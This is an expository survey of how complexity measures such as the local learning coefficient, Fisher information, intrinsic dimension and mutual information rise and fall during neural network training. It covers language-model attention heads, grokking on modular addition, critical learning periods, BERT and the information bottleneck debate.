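Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that weight decay lowers the rank of attention products, and found that this can make a language model worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that, in a language model with about a billion parameters, stronger decay lowered the rank of the attention matrices, but the default setting of 0.1 left them nearly full rank.

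On noisy lists, the rank fell but the LLC estimate did not, which is another reason not to assume that a collapse in rank produces a matching fall in the LLC.

### Single heads in the language model

The two-layer language model's LLC estimate dips in LM3, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured the refined LLC of each attention head to see how the heads change around this time.

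To find out what each head did, they ablated it and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. At the end of training, most heads were what they call multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, often three or four, that may have other text between them, as in "prevent ... from". The first layer had five multigram heads, two heads that attended to the previous token, and one that attended to the current token. The second layer had six multigram heads and two induction heads. Among the second-layer multigram heads, those with higher refined LLCs tended to have memorized more multigrams, which is some evidence that the measure reflects how much a head has memorized.

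To find out how much of this information concerned simple patterns, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the target in place of real text. By this measure, the refined LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall during LM3, while those of the second-layer heads rose. The second-layer values also fell in LM5, but much less.

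The ablations show that, at step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". By step 50,000, such completions were no longer among the predictions it affected most, and it mainly helped to close brackets and quotation marks. Another first-layer head initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". A second-layer head later took over this role, and the first-layer head continued to predict "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago".

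Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads were now passing information to second-layer heads that handled more complex patterns. They tested this on a second-layer head that specialized in closing brackets, using path patching:

1. Replace the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, run the model, and record the output of the bracket head.
2. Run the model again with its first layer intact, but put the recorded output in place of the bracket head's normal output.
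3. Compare the loss with that of an ordinary run.

Any increase in loss must come from removing information that the first-layer heads normally send to the bracket head, since every other route through the model is intact. With nested brackets, the procedure increased the loss from about the time the first-layer heads appeared to change roles. With non-nested brackets, it increased the loss somewhat during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This is good evidence that the bracket head came to depend on the first layer for nested brackets in particular.

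The weights show a similar change. K-composition measures how much a second-layer head's attention scores depend on the directions in which a first-layer head writes its output. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose during LM4, with all the pairs changing together. Wang and colleagues call this cooperation between the heads the multigram circuit.

### Whether this explains the fall in LM3

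The complexity of the whole model could fall for a time if the first-layer heads were losing simple patterns faster than the second-layer heads were gaining complex ones. The timing of the refined LLCs makes this plausible. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland similarly said that the first layer seemed to be losing information about multigrams, but he added that the team did not fully understand the model.

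The clearest signs of the handover come after the fall in estimated complexity that it is supposed to explain. The ablations compare the heads at steps 8,500 and 50,000, so they can't show that the simple patterns were lost during LM3. The whole-model estimate had already stopped falling at step 8,500, when the first-layer heads were still predicting "transactions" and "years ago". K-composition also rose only in LM4, when the whole-model estimate was rising again.

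The evidence from LM3 itself is the fall in refined LLCs measured against the one-layer model, but this way of measuring could exaggerate the fall. As the two-layer model gets better than the one-layer model, their predictions diverge. The two-layer model's checkpoints are then no longer near a minimum of the loss that compares the two, which tends to lower the estimate. This effect can't easily explain why the first-layer values fell while the second-layer values rose.

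Three more models, which Wang and colleagues trained with different random seeds, provide stronger evidence against a simple link. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run, but in some runs the whole-model estimate did not fall at all. A fall in the heads' refined LLCs is therefore not enough to make the whole-model estimate fall.

The missing falls also make the LM3 fall seem less robust. Hoogland and colleagues saw it in all five of their runs, but Wang and colleagues used higher sampler settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 200). They also found that the fall nearly disappeared when they measured the original model on children's stories or computer code, and was larger and longer on scientific abstracts. They attribute shifts in the stage boundaries mainly to the sampler settings. A fall of 1.57 may be small enough for such choices to hide it.

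Refined LLCs can fall without the whole-model LLC falling, because they don't add up to it. In the two-channel linear network, each live channel has a refined LLC of 32 when the other is held fixed, and the whole network's LLC is also 32. If one channel dies and the other takes over its share, the dead channel's refined LLC drops to 1/2, but the whole network's LLC stays at 32. The second layer could take over a first-layer head's patterns in much the same way.

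Another possible cause is the formation of previous-token heads, which Hoogland and colleagues link to LM3. These heads are the first part of the circuit that later supports in-context learning. Wang and colleagues found that the two heads involved had started out predicting simple sequences. Replacing many memorized sequences with the single rule "attend to the previous token" could reduce the number of weights that need precise values. But the early fall in the one-layer language model is a reason to be cautious about both this explanation and the multigram one.

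One way to test the multigram explanation would be to rerun training from step 6,500 to step 8,500 with the weights of the first-layer multigram heads frozen. If the whole-model complexity estimate still fell by about as much, changes in those heads could not be the cause.

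## The cleanup phase of grokking compared

It is hard to say what the language model or the list-sorter lost while its LLC estimate fell. Grokking is a useful comparison because researchers have identified what the network loses. A network groks when it fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic. During the last phase, called cleanup, the network loses the mechanism it had used to memorize its training examples.

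### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. The network had four attention heads, an MLP with 512 hidden units and no layer normalization. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. Each step used all of these training pairs, so one step was one epoch. The optimizer was AdamW with a strong weight decay of 1. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs.

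Nanda and colleagues worked out the final algorithm from the network's weights. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It does this on several circles at once, and the score of a candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

for five values of k, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998, but k = 35 gives that answer −0.990.

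A memorized solution has no such pattern, so the researchers expected it to be spread over all the frequencies. This let them separate the two solutions by deleting frequencies from the network's output scores:

- For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies. This loss is low if the general algorithm works well by itself.
- For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and used only the training pairs. This loss is low if the network can still answer from memory.

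They also tracked the sum of the squared weights, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the embedding and output weights were spread across frequencies. The coefficient is high when a few frequencies dominate.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
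| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network is relying less on memorization. This shift seems to be mostly complete on the training pairs by the time the excluded loss levels off, but what remains of the memorized solution still worsens predictions for other pairs. The test loss drops when these remains shrink, well after the general algorithm has formed. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup.

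Cleanup leaves behind some components that raise the network's loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from the trained network's output, its loss fell by another 70 percent.

Four more runs went through the same phases. Memorization ended around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases began at different times. Both loss measures require the final network's key frequencies, so one can compute them only after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of progress measures, which are quantities that track a mechanism inside a network before its effects show in behavior.

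### Why weight decay removes the memorized solution

Weight decay acts roughly like an extra term in the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a general circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one, meaning that it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once the network has fitted its training data, it can lower the total loss further by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. The general circuit must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalize without a delay.

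A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose the general circuit adds g to the score of the correct answer and the memorizing circuit adds m. On the training examples, only the total g + m matters. Multiplying all the weights of a simple network with κ layers by a factor s multiplies its output by s^κ. If a contribution of 1 requires a weight norm of P_G from the general circuit and P_M from the memorizing one, the penalty is proportional to

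P_G² · g^(2/κ) + P_M² · m^(2/κ)

When P_M is twice P_G and κ = 1, the weight decay penalty for a given total is lowest if the general circuit supplies 80 percent of that total and the memorizing circuit supplies 20 percent. At the same ratio with κ of 2 or more, the penalty is lowest if the general circuit supplies the whole total. Varma and colleagues show in a similar model that weight decay can either remove the less efficient circuit or only weaken it, depending on κ.

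The efficiency of the two circuits also depends on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store each additional example, while a general one already handles it. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned modular addition did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the general ones.

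The theory also predicted two effects that the researchers had not seen reported before. First, if a network that has grokked continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution, and accuracy on pairs outside that set should collapse. This collapse, which the researchers call ungrokking, did occur, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Second, a network trained on a set near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with a late rise to only partial accuracy, 83 percent in one example.

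Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory, since few other explanations of grokking predict it. It also shows that weight decay removes whichever circuit needs larger weights, even when that is the general one, as it is on a small enough training set.

### Grokking without weight decay

In the setting of Nanda and colleagues, a network without weight decay never grokked. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the general circuit did not form at all. Among other regularizers, dropout produced grokking in all three runs at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

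Networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar regularizing effect, which adds to that of weight decay. Thilak and colleagues had proposed another cause of grokking, the "slingshot", a repeated instability that arises with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Nanda and colleagues think slingshots may act as a hidden regularizer when there is no weight decay. Slingshots are not needed when there is weight decay, since many one-layer networks trained with it grokked without slingshots.

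In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) report that networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay strengths. In one comparison, a four-layer network grokked in all five runs with a decay of 0.0005 and in none of five with 0.002. They think the stronger decay kept the network from memorizing the training set. But the two settings also differed in learning rate and network width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

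### The LLC of memorizing and general solutions

A network that has only memorized gets most new pairs wrong, so it is far from a minimum of the population loss, where the LLC is normally defined. Researchers therefore change the definition for such a network and measure how tightly the loss *on the training pairs* constrains the weights.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, compared fully trained networks for different moduli p. For networks that had learned to add, the LLC estimate was about 8p, twice the theoretical minimum they expected. For networks trained on a random table of answers, the estimate grew like p². Up to p = 25, it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. Ignoring the offset, these formulas give about 200 for addition and 500 for the random table at p = 25. This agrees well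 with Varma and colleagues' argument that each additional example makes memorizing more demanding.

The LLC should therefore fall when a network moves from one solution to the other. Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training. Their estimates closely followed the loss on held-out pairs, even though they used only training pairs. A commenter on the post objected that the estimate was rising when the network started to generalize, possibly because the training loss was falling. Panickssery and Vaintrob warn that estimates made away from a minimum depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

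*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) gives clearer evidence of a fall. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, on addition modulo 53, with a weight decay of only 0.00001. The LLC estimate, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs climbed. It kept falling after accuracy levelled off, then reached a plateau.

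Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the total curvature of the loss. It rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the network had generalized, then rose while the estimate kept falling. The regression transformer's curves diverged in the same way. Cullen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network's internal representation keeps getting simpler while the remaining active directions become steeper.

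This is plausible, but flattening in many weakly curved directions could also have lowered the estimate, as it could have in the regression model. Growing confidence may have caused the fall in the list-sorter, but it is less of a concern here because the network's loss was a squared error, whose curvature with respect to the outputs is constant.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in complexity happened during cleanup. The published curves show loss and accuracy rather than restricted and excluded loss, so readers can match the phases only by when accuracy rose. The part of the fall that came after accuracy levelled off does not correspond to any part of the test-loss drop that marks cleanup.

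### A gap between the formulas and the fall

Cullen and colleagues also derived exact formulas for the LLC of such networks. With K hidden units, a network that memorizes by adjusting only its output weights has an LLC of at most pK/2. A typical network that has learned useful hidden features has an LLC of

K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for the general solution. The second value is higher, which does not fit a fall in complexity, but the two are not really comparable because the first counts only the output weights and the second counts all the weights. The researchers note that the second value is lower if fewer hidden units do distinct work. By their formula, it would drop below 27,136 with 343 or fewer such units. The evidence for a fall in this network therefore comes from the sampled estimates, and the formulas do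 not yet explain it.

The studies found different effects of network size. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though all the networks generalized. They conclude that a wide network does not simply contain the small network's solution plus spare units. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments, larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The different architectures may explain the discrepancy, but the results mean that the general solution to modular addition has no single LLC.

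*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports an experiment with 500 networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs for p = 53. Only 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of these networks before and after grokking, and tried to predict how long grokking takes from the change in free energy, which combines the loss and the LLC. The relationship had the expected direction, but the fit was poor. Knowing the complexity of the two solutions therefore helps little in predicting when a network will move between them.

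Lakkapragada also mentions a counterexample from a different task, fitting sine waves. A wide network that memorized the data had a lower LLC than a small model that generalized, because the wide network was so degenerate. The two models had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict a fall in LLC within a single run, but it is a good reason not to treat a low LLC as a sign of generalization.

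### Other measures of complexity during grokking

Some researchers measure the complexity of a network's activations (the vectors it computes for its inputs) instead of its weights. *Less is More* (2025) uses the local dimension of these vectors, which is 1 where they lie along a curve and 2 where they lie on a surface, however many coordinates they have. The local dimension can be estimated from the distances r₁ and r₂ between a vector and its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, because the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/d for points spread evenly over d dimensions.

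The experiment trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 197. The training sets contained between 10 and 50 percent of the pairs, with five runs for each size. In every case, the mean local dimension of the last layer's vectors rose during the first few thousand steps. The runs with more than 20 percent of the pairs grokked, and in those runs the dimension then dropped clearly, starting at about the time accuracy on held-out pairs began to rise. The dimension was estimated from training pairs alone, while training loss and accuracy did not predict which runs would grok.

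Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a sharp drop in another measure at the moment of generalization. They first use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

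F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

F is 10 when ten features are equally active, and close to 1 when one of them accounts for almost all the activity. A drop in F means the network's activity has become concentrated in fewer features.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss and colleagues also report that complexity rises and then falls, using a measure based on how far the network can be compressed.

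These different measures fall at around the same time, which is encouraging, but they don't all confirm a lower LLC. A network's activations can use fewer dimensions without its weights gaining more freedom to vary, and the reverse is also possible. For example, one channel in the two-channel linear network can become inactive with no change in the LLC.

Something similar could happen in cleanup, because the memorized and general solutions can compensate for small changes in each other on the training pairs. Removing the memorized solution may therefore lower the LLC much less than we would expect from the number of weights involved.

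### How much of the algorithm exists before generalization

The restricted loss already suggested that the general algorithm forms before the test loss drops. Two studies from 2026 find parts of that algorithm in networks that still fail on new pairs.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 hidden units on addition modulo 97. Most of the hidden units developed input weights that looked like square waves, alternating between a high and a low value. Swaroop read off each unit's main frequency and phases, and built a new network with perfect square waves for the input weights and perfect cosines for the output weights.

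In the most striking case, 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, and the fully trained networks never generalized. They got only 0.40 percent of held-out pairs right, less than the 1 percent expected from guessing, but the networks rebuilt from them got 95.8 percent right. Swaroop also rebuilt networks from when they first reached 99 percent training accuracy, before any grokking. The rebuilt versions again had substantial accuracy on held-out pairs, while the originals had almost none.

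The rebuilding is partly responsible for these results, because it amounts to a cleanup by hand that removes all irregularities and makes every hidden unit equally strong. But the procedure did not produce the same results when Swaroop applied it to random weights, so the frequencies and phases must already have contained much of the solution.

The networks that did grok also kept a minority of hidden units with no clear frequency. These units had weak connections to the output, and silencing them changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. Cleanup can thus leave a useless unit in place with little influence, instead of setting all its weights to zero.

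In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a less intrusive test. At intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's unchanged hidden layer, using only the training pairs, but never put the new layer into the network. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the new output layer reached 90 percent accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the networks' own accuracy on those pairs rose from zero to over 90 percent, while their training loss varied by less than 8 percent.

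The hidden layer was therefore good enough for generalization long before the output layer used it properly. The optimizer was unusual because every step had a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, so the delay may differ with AdamW.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later part of grokking similarly. Memorization is followed by two stages of generalization, in which weight decay prunes leftover noise and sharpens the features that the network has already begun to learn. If this is right, a fall in complexity at the time of generalization marks the loss of what had been interfering with a simple algorithm, rather than the algorithm's first appearance.

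### Cleanup and the regression transformer

The regression transformer's falling stages have some features in common with cleanup, but the differences are larger.

| | Cleanup in modular addition | Falling stages of the regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What shrinks | The memorized solution and the total size of the weights | Many layer normalization gains and parts of the embeddings |
| Likely driver | Weight decay, or sometimes another regularizer | Unknown, with no weight decay or dropout |
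| Training data | A small fixed set | New sequences at every step |
| Loss on ordinary new inputs | Drops suddenly | Falls slowly, by about 0.12 in total |
| Inputs outside the training distribution | None, since the task has only P² possible inputs | Error rises for unusually large inputs |
| Hessian trace | Falls, then rises while the LLC estimate still falls | Falls, then rises while the LLC estimate still falls |

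In the middle column, the trace comparison comes from Cullen and colleagues' networks, and most of the other entries come from Nanda and colleagues' networks. Nanda and colleagues' networks had no layer normalization, so cleanup does not depend on layer-normalization gains collapsing.

The memorized solution produced the right answers on the training pairs early on, and the excluded loss shows when it stopped doing so. For the regression model, we know which weights shrank but not what they had been doing. A similar measure could help: one could take the model at step 40,000, where the fall begins, delete the coordinates of the residual stream whose gains later vanish, and test it on both ordinary and very large inputs. If the error rose only for the large inputs, those coordinates were probably used for cases that almost never occur in training. If it rose for ordinary inputs too, some other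 part of the network must have later taken over their function.

The two processes could share a cause, even though the regression run used no weight decay. Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, and whatever replaces it in those cases might also act on the regression model. Varma and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both suggest an implicit effect of training, but neither group identifies it.

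The training data differ more clearly. Grokking needs a training set small enough to memorize. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and drew new ones at every step, the training and test losses fell together. With only 700 fixed examples, the same task produced grokking. In modular addition, the delay before generalization disappeared when the training set included at least 60 percent of the pairs. The regression model saw each of its 128 million training sequences only once, so memorizing them would not have helped its predictions, and a later stage probably had no memorized examples to remove. The model may instead have discarded a crude early method, which would be cleanup in a broader sense, but there is no direct evidence that it had such a method.

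The regression model's growing error on large inputs has more in common with ungrokking than with cleanup. In ungrokking, a network loses accuracy on pairs that are no longer in the training set, because weight decay removes a circuit whose weight penalty outweighs its benefit on the remaining pairs. Large inputs likewise had very little effect on the regression model's training loss. But ungrokking starts when researchers shrink the training set, whereas the regression model's data came from the same distribution throughout.

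## Late simplification seen with other measures of complexity

Other measures of complexity also rise and then fall during training, including in networks much larger than those that grok modular addition. Some describe the network's weights, which are simpler when the loss constrains them less. Others describe its internal representations, the vectors it computes from its inputs, which are simpler when they occupy fewer dimensions or preserve less detail. Still others describe the function from inputs to outputs.

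A small linear network shows that these changes need not occur together. Its hidden units are u₁x₁ and u₂x₂, and its output is v₁u₁x₁ + v₂u₂x₂. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the target is x₁. Suppose that u₁, v₁ and u₂ are 1 and v₂ is 0, so x₂ reaches the hidden layer but does not affect the output. If training moves u₂ to 0, the hidden vectors go from two dimensions to one. The function does not change, and the exact LLC remains 1.

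### Fisher information and critical learning periods

Fisher information concerns the weights. It measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. If the network gives label y the probability p(y|x) for input x, the total Fisher information is

E ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average runs over inputs from the dataset and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. In the linear example, if the answers have normal noise with variance 1, the total is u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂². It falls from 3 to 2 when u₂ goes to zero, even though the LLC stays the same. Fisher information approximates the Hessian of the loss, so it measures curvature and has the same blind spots.

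Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tracked this total in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The total rose sharply at first, then started to fall when test accuracy began to level off, though accuracy kept improving slightly. They interpret the rise as memorization and the fall as forgetting, in which the network eliminates redundant connections and discards irrelevant variation in the data. But the network's growing confidence could also lower the total, as it could in the list-sorter, even if no connection has become redundant.

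The total also depends on training settings. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs had much less Fisher information when the batches were small. Lau and colleagues found that small batches also lowered the LLC estimate. In the 2019 paper, training on fewer classes lowered the Fisher information too, so this measure partly reflects how much the network had to learn.

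Achille and colleagues were mainly interested in whether networks lose the ability to learn from new data. For the first part of training, they blurred the images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them back to 32 by 32. They then trained for another 160 epochs on sharp images. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, at worst about three times that of a network that had seen only sharp images. They call the early period in which blur does lasting damage a critical period, after a similar effect in animals, such as kittens that have one eye covered early in life and never develop normal vision in that eye.

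In another experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most damage around epoch 30 and little or none late in training. The damage closely followed the curve of Fisher information in a normally trained network.

Measurements of individual layers suggest that the network lost the ability to redistribute information among its layers. Networks trained on sharp images had most of their Fisher information in the middle layers, while networks trained on blurred images had more in the top layers. If the blur ended early, the information moved back toward the middle, but if it ended after total Fisher information had begun to fall, each layer's share stayed about the same.

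The networks could still learn in general, but they seem to have lost the ability to rebuild their processing of fine detail. When the researchers turned the images upside down or shuffled the labels instead of blurring the images, the networks recovered fully no matter when the change ended. Images of pure noise did less harm than blurred ones. It is unclear whether the fall in Fisher information causes this loss, because no experiment prevented the fall to see whether the networks stayed adaptable. Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a decaying learning rate cannot be their cause.

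### Three measures in one run of BERT

BERT is a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it three times with different random seeds and tracked several complexity measures in each run. The model had 12 layers, and its vectors had 768 coordinates.

The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this drop, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often the best head for each relation attended to the right word. Slightly later, the model started to improve quickly on a grammar test, in which it had to prefer sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" to ones like "These patients do respect himself".

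The complexity measures changed at the same two points:

- The intrinsic dimension concerns the representations. Chen and colleagues estimated it for the vector at a special token that opens each passage, with the nearest-neighbor method also used on grokking runs. It fell steeply just before the heads specialized, rose until the grammar scores took off, and then declined for the rest of the period studied.
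- The squared length of the loss gradient, which they used as a stand-in for Fisher information, concerns the weights. It rose sharply while the heads specialized and declined slowly after the grammar scores took off.
- The norm of the weights rose throughout, and faster once the grammar scores took off.

As the model's grammar improved, it became simpler by the first two measures and more complex by the third. Chen and colleagues describe the first two declines as falling "functional complexity", but one measure describes how the vectors at a single token are spread out and the other how sensitive the loss is to the weights, so neither measures the function directly.

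The gradient measure also differs from Fisher information because it uses the word that occurred in the text instead of one drawn from the model's predictions. In Achille and colleagues' image classifiers, the size of gradients computed from the true labels showed no clear trend, unlike the Fisher information. A gradient averaged over many examples also shrinks whenever training approaches a minimum, however complex the network is.

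Chen and colleagues tested whether the specialized heads matter by adding a loss term that rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically related words. Penalizing this attention throughout training raised the loss at step 100,000 from 1.77 to 2.02 and lowered accuracy on the grammar test from 74 to 67 percent. Rewarding it throughout raised the loss even more, to 2.39, and left grammar accuracy at 74 percent. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss, 1.75, but this advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

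The specialized heads thus helped the model learn grammar, but forcing this fairly simple structure on the model from the start made it worse overall. These experiments changed the attention heads directly, so they do not show whether the later decline in complexity helped the model or just happened alongside its progress.

### The dispute over information compression

The best-known claim of late simplification concerns how much information a hidden layer's representation, its activity T, contains about the input X. The mutual information I(X;T) measures this in bits. Similarly, I(T;Y) measures how much information T contains about the correct label Y.

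In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 inputs. The networks had up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units each. Every hidden unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

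Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the results over 50 networks trained on 85 percent of the inputs. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. The change came at around epoch 350, when the average gradient became small compared with its random variation between batches. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the noise in training was making the weights wander at random, which removed details of the input that the network didn't need. They believed this compression was largely responsible for deep networks' ability to generalize.

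Their results differed when they trained networks on only 5 percent of the inputs. Compression then also removed much of the information about the label, and the networks did worse on the full set of inputs.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed the claims that compression is a general phase of training, that it causes generalization, and that noise in training produces it. Their basic objection is that the true mutual information is normally infinite when a network computes continuous values without adding noise. Any finite value comes from the bins used to estimate it, which are not part of the network.

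They illustrate this with a single unit that computes tanh(wx), where x comes from a standard normal distribution. With 30 bins, the measured information depends on w as follows:

| Weight w | Measured information about x |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits |

When w is small, all the outputs are close to zero and fall into a few bins. When w is 1, they spread over the whole range. When w is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin indicates little more than the sign of x. But the exact output determines x in all three cases, because tanh never gives two inputs the same output. Weights often grow during training, so the measured information in a tanh network can rise and then fall without the network discarding anything.

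A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit and its measured information keeps growing with w. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original networks, the compression phase disappeared. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using another way of estimating information.

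They also trained tanh networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes the random variation between batches. These networks compressed about as much as before, so that variation was not the cause. Tanh networks trained on 30 percent of the data compressed while overfitting, whereas some linear networks generalized well without compressing.

Saxe and colleagues did find one kind of compression, in a linear network given 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were only noise. The hidden layer's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall, so measuring only the total would have missed the compression. The compression happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

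Later work has mostly changed how researchers interpret compression. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) studied networks that add noise to their own hidden layers, which makes the mutual information finite. They found that the mutual information fell when the representations of inputs from the same class gathered into tight clusters, and that earlier measurements with bins had detected the same clustering. They also provided evidence that compression may not cause generalization.

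It is unclear how general the effect is. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) responds to Saxe and colleagues with estimators that adjust to the range of a network's activity, and reports compression in networks whose activity has no upper limit. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) reports compression mostly on the training data. In its experiments, stopping training early to avoid overfitting usually meant stopping before compression began. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression phase in a network with noisy layers, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers.

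Clustering is a real change in a network's representations and may well be useful. But a fall in binned information is weak evidence that the network has forgotten anything about its inputs, and we can infer little from it about the complexity of the weights or the function the network computes.

### Expansion and compression in language-model pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of estimating information by measuring only how the representations are spread out. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through saved checkpoints and collected the final layer's vector at the last token of each passage. They then calculated pᵢ, the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), the formula that Bereska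 and colleagues used to count effective features. It is 4 if the vectors vary equally in four directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

In OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, the effective rank changed in three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. The rank dropped quickly at the start, while the learning rate was increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold before declining. Layers throughout the networks followed the same pattern. The larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of a further expansion and contraction late in training.

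Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a simple lookup method to see what the models were learning in each phase. For each token, this method finds the longest stretch of text leading up to it that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed that stretch there. On trivia questions, the stretch was at most four tokens long 72 percent of the time, so agreement with the method mainly reflects knowledge of short phrases.

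Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved during both the expansion and the contraction, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose mostly during the contraction.

The comparison with the lookup method is one of the few measurements here that concern the input-output function, and it suggests that the function did not become simpler when the representations contracted. The models had already matched statistics of short phrases, and they went on to use information that those statistics don't contain, presumably from longer stretches of text. Using that information seems to require a more complex function.

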